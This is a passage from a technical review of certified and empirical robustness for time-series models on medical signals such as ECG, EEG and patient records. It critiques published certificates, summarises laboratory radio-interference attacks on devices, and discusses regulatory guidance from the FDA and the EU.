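per sample. For a series of 24 samples, it covers 0.13 per sample. The heart-trace attack in the first section changed all 3,000 samples by 0.02, which is a Euclidean distance of 1.10. To rule out that attack with the same noise, the smoothed model would need a vote share of 98.6%.

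More noise would increase the radius if the model could still recognise the signal. Cohen and colleagues point out that large images tolerate more noise than small ones because neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information. The same should be true of signals recorded at a higher sampling rate. Doubling the rate lets a model average pairs of samples and so tolerate about 1.4 times as much noise, but the guarantee per sample stays the same.

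A longer recording doesn't necessarily let the model tolerate more noise. If the diagnosis depends on one brief event, ten times as much recording adds little information about that event. At the same $\sigma$ and vote share, the guarantee for 30,000 samples falls to about 0.004 per sample.

Some sequence models tolerate little noise. *When Certificates Fail* (Bindra, 2026) tested EEGNet on four-class motor imagery from nine people. Adding Gaussian noise of strength 0.5 to standardised signals lowered its accuracy from 59.4% to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Noise of strength 0.1 lowered it only to 56.8%. An ordinarily trained EEGNet could therefore vote reliably only under weak noise, which would keep its certified radius small. Cohen and colleagues train their models on noisy inputs to reduce this problem.

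### Why Euclidean distance misjudges time shifts

Suppose a 10-second heart trace has 12 beats, each a single-sample spike of height 1. Moving every spike one sample (3 milliseconds) later changes 24 samples by 1, so the Euclidean distance is $\sqrt{24}$, or about 4.9. That is more than seven times the certified radius of 0.64.

A model may stay accurate under shifts that the certificate doesn't cover. When Bindra shifted the brain recordings by 32 samples, EEGNet's accuracy fell by only 1.7 percentage points.

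Other noise distributions give certified regions with different shapes. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes an asymmetric version of smoothing that allows larger changes in some directions than in others. This could suit patient records, where less change is tolerable in potassium than in heart rate. Asymmetric smoothing doesn't solve the problem of time shifts, because which entries a shift changes depends on where the peaks are.

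A defender can certify robustness to a uniform time shift by adding the noise to the timing instead of the values. If the defender shifts each copy by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 samples, and the classifier assigns 90% of the copies to the same class, the theorem covers shifts of up to about 12.8 samples, whatever the length of the recording. The guarantee requires enough signal beyond both ends of the window. It covers only shifts of the whole recording, not changes to the gaps between beats.

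### Reducing the variance of the vote

The model misclassifies a noisy copy of the input when the noise pushes the margin, the lead of the right class over the other, below zero. Making the margin vary less therefore raises the right class's share of the votes. A self-ensemble method proposed for time series in 2024 reduces this variation by averaging several predictions from one trained network before each vote.

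If the predictions vary equally and every pair has correlation $\rho$, averaging $K$ of them multiplies the standard deviation of the margin by

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (K-1)\rho}{K}} .$$

Suppose the margin is normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.78. The vote share is then 90%. Averaging five predictions with a correlation of 0.5 reduces the standard deviation to 0.60 and raises the share to about 95%. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the radius grows from 0.64 to 0.83.

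Each vote now needs five predictions, although the developer trains only one network. Using the same computation to classify five times as many noisy copies would not have this effect, because it would only make the estimate of the 90% more precise. Averaging has no benefit if the predictions always make the same errors, and it makes the wrong answer more certain if the average margin is negative.

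### Statistical features as a budget

In *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, Belkhouja and Doppa (2022) replace Euclidean distance with differences in summary statistics. Their method, TSA-STAT, limits how far an attack may change statistics such as each channel's mean, standard deviation and skewness. In one data set, they found series from different classes within 0.3 of each other. A typical FGSM perturbation on that data is about the same size, so it could turn a series into one from another class.

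However, these statistics ignore the order of the readings. Shuffling the 3,000 samples of a heart trace leaves its mean, standard deviation and skewness unchanged but destroys every heartbeat. The attack may not produce such extreme examples, but a guarantee based on these statistics would have to cover them.

To calculate their certificate, Belkhouja and Doppa collect two sets of votes, one using noise with a mean of zero and the other using noise with a chosen mean for each channel. If the same class wins both, they calculate a bound $\delta$ with a formula based on Rényi divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. They claim that the model's prediction stays the same for every series whose channel means differ from the original's by at most $\delta$.

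The proof doesn't support that claim. It compares votes under two kinds of noise, so at most it covers raising or lowering a whole channel by a constant, not all the other series with a similar mean. If it did cover those, a model would have to give the same answer to any two series with equal means, including the heart trace and its shuffled version.

The formula also appears to lack a matrix inverse. For a single channel with noise variance $s^2$, the divergence between the two noise distributions, whose means differ by $\mu$, should be proportional to $\mu^2/s^2$. The published derivation uses $\mu^2 s^2$, so the bound grows as the noise shrinks. If the votes stay the same, cutting the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1 makes the bound ten times as large, whereas Cohen and colleagues' radius would shrink to a tenth.

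Belkhouja and Doppa report a bound of at least 1 for about 28% of the test series in one activity-recognition data set, but that figure does not measure guaranteed robustness because the proof contains these mistakes. Their training results don't depend on the proof. For example, training on TSA-STAT examples raised one model's clean accuracy from 90% to 97% on a simulated data set.

### A certificate under dynamic time warping

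In *Fortifying Time Series*, Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first certificate under DTW. Their three-stage method applies to anomaly detectors, including those already trained.

**Smoothing the score.** The detector scores 1,000 noisy copies of each window and uses the median. In the earlier example of the failing pump, the alarm threshold is 1 and the median score is now 1.3. With $\sigma = 0.5$, an attack that changes the window by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.64 cannot push the median below the 10th percentile of the original scores. If that percentile is 1.05, the alarm still sounds.

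At each time step, the method records the highest and lowest values of the original series within a few steps on either side, to form an envelope. If DTW may shift readings by no more than that many steps, it can match a reading only to values inside the envelope. The Euclidean distance from another series to the envelope, called the Keogh lower bound, is therefore never more than that series' DTW distance from the original.

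The method converts the certified Euclidean radius $r$ into a DTW radius. It calculates the minimum distance by which any series more than $r$ away must fall outside the envelope. Any series with a smaller DTW distance lies within $r$, where the Euclidean certificate already applies.

The conversion fails if the envelope is wide enough to contain changes of size $r$. For the series (0,0,1,0,0), with warping of up to one step, the envelope allows a change of 1 at each of the three middle positions, a total Euclidean change of $\sqrt{3}$, or 1.73. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 1,000 copies, $r$ can't exceed 1.23, so this series gets no DTW certificate. Signals with sharp peaks, such as heart traces, are therefore the hardest to certify this way.

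The published formula for the DTW radius also gives values that are too large, because it assumes that an attacker would place all the excess change at one time step. If the envelope leaves room for 0.2 at each of 25 steps, a Euclidean change of 1, and $r$ is 1.1, the formula gives a DTW radius of 0.30. But a series that differs by 0.22 at every step is 1.1 away and exceeds the envelope by only 0.02 at each step, a Euclidean total of 0.10. The general lower limit is $r$ minus the room in the envelope, here 0.10. The error inflates the radii but does not affect which windows receive a certificate.

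Some of the largest reported radii are doubtful for another reason. With noise of 0.5, Liu and colleagues list maximum radii above 2.3, but 1,000 copies can certify a radius of at most 1.23 at their stated confidence of 99.9%. Certifying a radius of 2.3 would take millions of copies.

The share of windows with a certificate ranged from 11% to almost 100%, depending on the data and the detector. A window is certified if the detector's answer is provably stable, even if that answer is wrong. On credit-card data, 99.86% of windows were certified for one detector, while its F1 score fell from 0.192 to 0.003.

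The next table shows how window length affects one detector on server data. The last three columns give the share of windows with a certificate when DTW may shift readings by up to 2, 4 or 10 steps.

| Window length | F1, undefended | F1, smoothed | 2 steps | 4 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.571 | 0.671 | 94.4% | 92.6% | 91.0% |
| 50 | 0.675 | 0.624 | 82.8% | 78.0% | 71.1% |
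| 100 | 0.656 | 0.447 | 79.7% | 71.5% | 63.3% |
| 200 | 0.681 | 0.440 | 48.5% | 41.1% | 33.3% |

Longer windows give an attacker more points to change without leaving the envelope, and a wider warping range widens the envelope. Smoothing also reduces detection performance more on long windows.

Liu and colleagues then attacked the detectors with a DTW budget of 1.0. This is well above the typical certified radius, so this part of the study tests robustness empirically rather than certifying it. On one data set, the attack lowered the undefended F1 score from 0.682 to 0.084. Under attack, the score was 0.761 with standard smoothing and 0.948 with the new method. Converting a radius to DTW does not change which alarms the detector raises, so the difference between the two defences must come from other parts of the method, such as the median or an added denoising step.

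The main computational load is 1,000 detector runs per window. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this overhead but publish no running times. A system that scores a new window every second would need to finish those runs within a second or raise its alarms late.

### Verifying recurrent networks step by step

Unlike smoothing, formal verification can give a guarantee without sampling error. A verifier can treat a recurrent network as a deep ordinary network with one copy of the recurrent layer for each time step. Cohen and colleagues note that by 2019 no exact method had handled networks with more than about 100,000 activations. A recurrent layer with 100 units, copied for each step of a 3,000-sample heart trace, has 300,000.

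Exact methods have to consider which units could switch on or off within the allowed perturbations. If 20 units could go either way at each of 48 hourly steps, there are $2^{960}$ combinations. Solvers rule out many combinations at once, but their worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the length of the series. LSTMs are harder still because they multiply gates that vary smoothly and so don't split into a finite number of on-off cases.

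Bounding methods avoid the search by calculating a range for every value and passing the ranges from step to step. The simplest version takes time proportional to the length of the series, but the ranges can quickly become too wide to be useful. Suppose a network has an internal state of two numbers and rotates it by 45 degrees at each step, ignoring any nonlinear parts. Rotation never makes a perturbation larger, but a verifier that keeps a separate range for each number must enclose the rotated box formed by the two ranges in a new box $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide. After 48 steps, the calculated range is almost 17 million times too wide.

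Tighter methods track how the values depend on each other and on the original input. If they trace the bounds at every step back to the start, computation time grows roughly with the square of the length of the series, so a 3,000-step series would take about 3,900 times as long as a 48-step one.

Assuming a realistic limit on the attacker can reduce this computation. If an attacker can change only the last 10 readings of a live stream, the verifier can compute the network's exact state before those readings and has to analyse only the last 10 steps, however long the stream has been running.

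### When a check passes but the model fails

Another way to bound a network is to multiply the largest amount by which each layer can amplify a change. The product is an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant $L$ of the whole network, whereas the ECG design described earlier limited sensitivity only in its final layers. If the perturbation has size at most $\epsilon$, the vector of output scores $m$ satisfies

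$$\|m(x+\delta) - m(x)\| \le L\epsilon .$$

Bindra checked this inequality on EEGNet in July 2026. It held for all nine people at every budget, but PGD with a budget of 0.25 lowered mean accuracy by 25.7 percentage points, from 59.4% to about 33.7%. The abstract calls this a 25.7% drop, but the relative drop is 43%.

The two results are compatible because the inequality only limits how far the scores move, and the decision can change within that limit. Suppose the scores for two classes are 2 and 1, $L$ is 40 and $\epsilon$ is 0.25. The check allows the scores to move by up to 10. An attack that changes them to 1 and 2 moves them by only 1.41, so the check passes even though the decision is now wrong. If $L$ is a valid upper limit, no attack within the budget can make this check fail, so passing it is little evidence of safety.

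A certificate for the decision also uses the margin, the gap between the top score and the runner-up. Moving the scores by $L\epsilon$ can change that gap by at most $\sqrt{2}L\epsilon$, so the decision is safe if

$$\text{margin} > \sqrt{2}\,L\epsilon .$$

In the example, the margin is 1 and the right-hand side is 14.1, so the model would get no certificate. Bindra also ran this test, and it certified none of the recordings at any non-zero budget. The margin-based certificate therefore never gave a false guarantee, but it was not useful because the limit on $L$ was too loose.

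Bindra describes the result as independent of the model's design because PGD also lowered the accuracy of two classical EEG decoders, by 33.5 and 24.4 points. But the study did not treat those decoders as certified models, so their losses show that they are vulnerable but not that a certificate missed the vulnerability. Bindra suggests calculating tighter limits around actual recordings, which might certify some of them.

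### Inserted, deleted and replaced events

Gaussian noise makes no sense for program calls or diagnosis codes, but a smoothed model can delete events at random instead, as RS-Del (2023) does. Suppose the model deletes each event independently with probability $q$, and let $p$ again be the share of votes for the original answer.

If an attacker inserts $k$ events, random deletion removes all of them with probability $q^k$. What remains then has exactly the same distribution as a noisy copy of the original. In the worst case, every other copy votes against the original answer, so its share is at least $q^k p$. Similar arguments give limits for deletions and replacements:

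| Attacker's edits | Lowest possible vote share | Edits covered with $q = 0.9$, $p = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| $k$ insertions | $q^k p$ | 6 |
| $k$ deletions | $1 - (1-p)/q^k$ | 21 |
| $k$ replacements | $p - 1 + q^k$ | 5 |

The answer stays the same as long as its share of the votes is above one half. Deletions are the easiest edits to cover because the votes already come from copies with most of the events missing. To cover even one insertion, the model must discard more than half of the sequence on average.

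Deleting that much can leave too little of a short sequence to classify. The attacks of Rosenberg and colleagues inserted up to 93 calls into a 140-call window. Covering 93 insertions with a vote share of 95% would require deleting 99.3% of the calls, which leaves about one call per window. The diagnosis-code attack of Ye and colleagues is easier to cover because it replaced at most five of roughly 180 codes. A deletion rate of 90% would be enough at the same vote share, but the model would have to reach that share from about 18 codes per patient.

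An edit certificate can also guarantee a wrong prediction if it covers edits that change the true class. In the earlier payment example, a monitor certified against one deletion would still classify the case as compliant after someone deleted the approval step. Developers should therefore certify robustness only to edits that leave the true class unchanged, for example by never deleting approval steps at random and excluding changes to those steps from the attacker's allowed edits.

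### Irregular patient records

It is unclear whether anyone has published a certificate for patient records with irregular measurements. None of the studies above tested a certificate on such records, and their methods would need changes to work on them.

Filling gaps before adding noise would weaken the guarantee. Suppose a hospital measures potassium once and software copies the result into 24 hourly entries. An attacker who changes the measurement by 0.15 on a rescaled range then changes all 24 entries. The Euclidean distance between the original and altered series is 0.73, which exceeds the radius of 0.64 in the earlier example. If the smoothed model adds noise to the single measurement and then fills the gaps, the distance is only 0.15. Cohen and colleagues' theorem allows this order because $f$ can include any processing done after the noise is added.

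A guarantee that covers added and missing tests would also require random deletion. The two guarantees can be combined, since the theorem also allows $f$ to be random. Suppose 99% of votes agree when the model adds noise of 0.5 to every value and then deletes 90% of the measurements. A change of length 0.3 in the values could lower the share to about 95.8%, and six added tests could lower it further to 50.9%, which is still a majority and so preserves the answer. A late laboratory result would count as a replacement, because the attacker removes a measurement from one time and adds it at another. The main difficulty would be training a model that still reaches 99% agreement on a tenth of a patient's measurements, with noise added to each.

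## Evidence from deployed systems and from regulators

None of the studies above documents an attacker using an adversarial example against a time-series model in clinical use. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, wrote that cutting-edge attacks had "yet to be found" in health care. A summary of their article by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2019) adds that adversarial examples had made little impact in any field outside research. Both statements are seven years old, so they can't rule out later cases.

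### Tampering, hacking and adversarial examples

Suppose a patient's true glucose is 66 milligrams per decilitre, too low for more insulin. If an attacker replaces the reading with 180 and the model recommends a dose, the attack is data tampering. The recommendation is correct for a reading of 180, and a more robust model would make the same one. If the attacker takes over the pump and orders the dose directly, bypassing the model, the attack is device hacking. An adversarial example alters the readings in a way that makes the model's output wrong, though a clinician would still interpret them correctly.

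Hackers have attacked hospitals, but none of the attacks described here involved fooling a model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, cites two of them in its current security guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026). The WannaCry ransomware affected hospital systems and devices around the world, and a 2020 attack on a German hospital forced staff to divert patients elsewhere. EEG software also has ordinary security bugs. IOActive (2016), a security company, showed that a malformed file header could crash an EEG server remotely.

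Medical billing is harder to classify. Some US providers "upcode", or bill for a more expensive service than the one they performed. Upcoding is tampering, because the claim describes a service that nobody provided, although Finlayson described such practices as possible "proto-adversarial attacks" in Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019).

Another case from Finlayson and colleagues is closer to an adversarial example. The Endocrine Society's website advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject that combination. It recommended billing for component diseases such as hypertension instead. This small edit turns a rejection into an approval while every code on the claim is true. However, the approval may well be correct, and a fixed rule could have caused the rejection as easily as a trained model.

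### False signals sent by radio

Most experiments apply the perturbation directly to the model's input. A few researchers have instead altered the signal before a device digitises it. The wires between an electrode and its amplifier act as an antenna, and heart and brain signals are so weak that a modest transmitter nearby can induce a signal of similar strength. As of 2019, all publicly known attacks of this kind had taken place in laboratories.

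In *Ghost Talk*, Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues (2013) connected an ECG machine to a patient simulator set to ventricular fibrillation, a rhythm that kills within minutes without treatment. To send the machine a false heartbeat, they disconnected two of the leads, placed them within 5 centimetres of an antenna and transmitted the signal. After one to two minutes, the machine reported a pulse of 66 beats a minute.

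They also tested a pacemaker and three implantable defibrillators, with an amplifier producing about 10 watts. In open air, the false signal stopped all four devices from pacing, at median maximum distances of 0.68 to 1.57 metres. From 1.67 metres, it also made one defibrillator deliver a shock. But the body gives considerable protection. When the device and its leads were fully submerged in salt water, the signal never stopped the pacing. In a synthetic human body, it worked only within 8 centimetres of the leads, a figure based on two trials.

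Foo Kune and colleagues designed these signals to overwhelm the true signal, and their tests did not involve fooling a trained model, so the signals were not adversarial examples. One of their proposed defences uses physiology rather than a better classifier. Heart tissue can't respond again immediately after a beat, so an implant can send a pulse and check whether the beats it then senses are physically possible.

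Hossen, Tu and Hei (2023), in *A First Look at the Security of EEG-based Systems and Intelligent Algorithms*, fitted an EEG electrode cap to a watermelon, which conducts electricity much as a scalp does, and transmitted signals to it. They rescaled the recorded interference, added it to a public set of brain recordings, and ran six trained seizure detectors on the result. Interference in the 4–7 hertz band reduced a convolutional network's accuracy from 99.2% to 20%.

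The accuracy was 20% because the network labelled every recording as a seizure, as the published precision and recall show, and only a fifth of the test recordings contained one. The paper warns that an attack could hide a real seizure, but none of the six detectors missed one under this interference, and the results mostly show false alarms. The researchers chose the strength of the interference when they rescaled it, so the experiment also doesn't establish what a transmitter a metre away would do to a working detector.

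In *Brain-Hack*, Armengol-Urpi, Kovacs and Sarma (2023) attacked complete systems by transmitting false brain waves to research, open-source and consumer headsets. They made a virtual keyboard type letters of their choice, crashed a drone and made a meditation app report a calm state. They believed this was the first remote attack on an EEG device at the physical level. Hossen and colleagues had presented their work four months earlier, but *Brain-Hack* is the stronger demonstration because the false signals controlled working interfaces.

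The vulnerability database Vulners lists the attack on the meditation headset with a severity of 6.5 out of 10. The entry also includes an automated forecast of about a 0.1% probability of exploitation. Such forecasts are designed mainly for software flaws, so this one is weak evidence of how likely a radio attack is.

| Target | Distance | What else the attacker needed |
|---|---|---|
| ECG machine | 5 cm from the leads | Two disconnected leads |
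| Heart implants | Up to 1.67 m in air, 8 cm in a synthetic body | The make and model of the device |
| EEG board on a watermelon | 1.04 m | A directional antenna, but no access to the data or the model |
| Three EEG headsets | Nearby | A suitable radio signal, but no access to the data stream |

None of these experiments computed a small perturbation for a particular model and then delivered it by radio. That would be harder than sending a false heartbeat, because the receiving circuit distorts what it picks up. When Hossen and colleagues transmitted a pure 10-hertz wave, the recording also contained other frequencies. Such distortion might change a computed perturbation enough that it no longer fools the model.

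An attacker who can also influence training may be able to use a simpler signal. *EEG-Based Brain–Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks* (Meng, 2023) describes narrow, repeated pulses that an attacker can add while a device records EEG. The pulses trigger a backdoor, so they are not adversarial examples, but they are much easier to reproduce than a perturbation that specifies every sample.

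### Insiders with something to gain

Finlayson and colleagues don't expect many attackers to target patients. Finlayson told Axios that there are more effective ways to kill someone than manipulating a diagnosis. They point instead to financial incentives. US insurers process billions of claims a year and increasingly screen them with machine learning, while providers want to be paid as much as possible. The article describes medical fraud as a $250 billion industry. Adversarial methods could automate billing teams' manual search for the combination of codes that pays most or is least likely to trigger a fraud detector.

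The article's most relevant example for time series is a drug trial. If a regulator accepted an algorithm's reading of wearable sensor data as evidence that a treatment works, a company could add a perturbation to the recordings made after treatment. The company already holds the data, so the usual objection to digital attacks, that few real attackers could edit the model's input, doesn't apply.

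The motive can also be good. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a case where a patient badly needs an opioid but an automated risk score would block the doctor's request. The doctor could add phrases or codes to get it approved. Many people would sympathise, which makes it difficult to write a rule against the practice.

Even so, the article warns that keeping useful models out of hospitals until they are secure could do more harm than good, and that early rules might be based on the wrong threats. It suggests smaller steps, such as storing a digital fingerprint of each recording at the moment of capture. If the data that reaches the model has a different fingerprint, someone has changed it after capture.

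A fingerprint would expose a perturbation that a company added to stored trial data, unless the company also controlled the fingerprints. It would not expose a false radio signal, which enters before the device captures any data, or a billing code that was already false when someone typed it.

### Noise as the more common problem

The opposing view is that patients move, electrodes come loose and readings go missing every day, so developers should deal with those problems first. In *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise*, Venton, Harris and colleagues (2021) measured how much ordinary noise affects a model, but they don't take a position on whether it matters more than adversarial examples.

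Researchers took heart traces from 2,678 people who had either atrial fibrillation, ST depression or a normal heart. After filtering the traces, they added recorded noise from drifting baselines, electrode movement and body movement. They then converted each trace into an image for a network to classify. One kind of image, a scalogram, shows the signal's frequencies over time. The other, an attractor, shows the shape of the heartbeat but not its rate.

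A network trained on clean traces had an F1 score of 0.79 with scalograms and 0.70 with attractors. On traces with electrode or body movement, the scores fell by roughly 0.1 and 0.2. A drifting baseline lowered them by less than 0.04. Training on noisy traces recovered most of the loss, with scores of 0.77 and 0.65 on traces that combined all the noise types. It lowered the score on clean traces by less than 0.05.

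However, the added noise was heavy, with a typical size between 32% and 56% of the signal's, while most of the original recordings contained very little noise. The researchers also filtered the traces before adding the noise, whereas a real recorder would filter the signal and noise together. The study therefore shows that noise can seriously damage a model's performance, but not how often this happens in practice.

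As a rough illustration of why frequency matters, suppose a hospital records 100,000 heart traces a year, 5% of them are noisy, and noise causes an extra error in 10% of the noisy ones. Noise would then cause 500 extra errors a year. Attackers would have to succeed 500 times a year to cause as many, and they may have nothing to gain from attacking the hospital.

Attackers are a reasonable concern because they can push every error the same way and repeat this on thousands of claims, whereas noise favours no one in particular. Finlayson and colleagues also point out that an adversarial perturbation has almost no chance of arising by accident, so testing with ordinary noise won't reveal a model's vulnerability to one. Doctors often disagree about borderline cases, so someone who cheats by altering only those would be hard to catch.

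Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that general-purpose defences noticeably reduce accuracy and that hospital software is difficult to update, both of which count against deploying defences in hospitals. Accuracy would be lower for every patient, even if nobody ever attacked the system.

Neither side has counted the patients harmed, so the evidence can't settle the dispute in general, but it does suggest that priorities should depend on the use. At the bedside, noise is constant and an attacker gains little, so protecting against noise should come first. In insurance claims, and in clinical trials judged by an algorithm, the person supplying the data profits from the result, so attacks deserve attention even before anyone has documented one.

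### Whether hardening also helps with noise

The order would matter less if one defence dealt with both problems. A model that resists every change within a perturbation budget also resists any noise within it, but ordinary noise is often much larger than the budgets in these studies. The noise that Venton and colleagues added would typically be three to six times a budget of 0.1 standard deviations per sample.

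There is little direct evidence. In the insulin monitor experiments described earlier, training with medical rules helped against random noise, though less than against FGSM. RO-TS, which trains on time-warped examples, also did better than ordinary adversarial training under random noise in most cases. Neither study tested noise recorded from patients, and random noise is easier to simulate than noise from a moving electrode. Venton and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial training made networks more stable, but they didn't test adversarial training on heart traces.

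Training on random changes may not prepare a model for an attack, because such changes mostly cancel out. Venton and colleagues suggest that converting traces into attractor images might protect against small perturbations, and they say that this needs testing. The test would have to be adaptive, because an attractor image is a density plot, and counting the points in each part of it could cause gradient masking.

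Better measurement may help with both attacks and ordinary faults more than a hardened model would. The attack on the ECG machine relied on two disconnected leads, so an alarm for loose leads could have exposed it, and would also catch an ordinary loose electrode. According to the Vulners entry on the meditation headset, the app doesn't warn users about strong radio interference. Such a warning would be useful whether the interference came from an attacker or faulty equipment nearby.

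### What regulators ask for

The FDA issued the current version of its device security guidance on 3 February 2026. It covers devices that contain software even if they never connect to a network. It is not binding, though it explains how manufacturers can meet some requirements that are. The FDA recommends that manufacturers submit the results of several kinds of test:

- tests of whether each security measure works against the threats the manufacturer has identified
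- tests with malformed and unexpected inputs, including robustness tests and fuzz testing, which feeds software large numbers of odd inputs to see whether it fails
- analysis of the code and its known vulnerabilities
- penetration tests, in which testers try to break into the product

The guidance lists robustness as something to test, but its list of tests specifies no perturbation budget and includes no attack on a trained model. The malformed-input tests could miss an adversarial example, because it is a well-formed recording with plausible values. A manufacturer could send a heart monitor thousands of damaged files and fix every crash without running PGD on the model inside.

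It also recommends that manufacturers state how independent the testers were from the developers and submit any outside tester's original report. Both recommendations would suit adversarial testing well, because most of the defences in the earlier sections have been tested only by their designers.

The FDA also considers how an attack could harm many patients at once, mainly for devices that connect to other products or networks. But if thousands of unconnected monitors run the same neural network, a universal perturbation computed on one may work on all the others.

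The FDA addresses trained models more directly in a second document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the document's security section lists "model evasion", another term for attacks with adversarial examples, alongside risks such as data poisoning and performance drift. But the January 2025 document was still a draft in July 2026, marked "not for implementation". An FDA agenda places the final version on its B-list, for lower-priority guidance.

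In practice, the FDA's reviewers may already be asking for more. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, reports a dramatic increase in security questions about devices that use machine learning, even devices with only a USB port. It links the increase to the draft and to CR515:2025, an FDA-recognised report on the security of such devices. The firm advises manufacturers, so it sees many applications but also has an interest in making the process sound demanding. Its examples concern training data and privacy, not altered inputs.

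Article 15 of the EU's AI Act names adversarial examples and requires providers of high-risk systems to address them where appropriate. It doesn't specify an attack, a budget or a level of robust accuracy. The 2025 NIST taxonomy gives regulators and developers a common vocabulary for attacks and defences, but it isn't a testing standard.

The FDA's list of security tests, Article 15 and the NIST taxonomy do not prescribe a test for time-series inputs. A manufacturer who wanted to run one would have to choose the distance, budget and attack, and persuade the regulator that those choices were reasonable.
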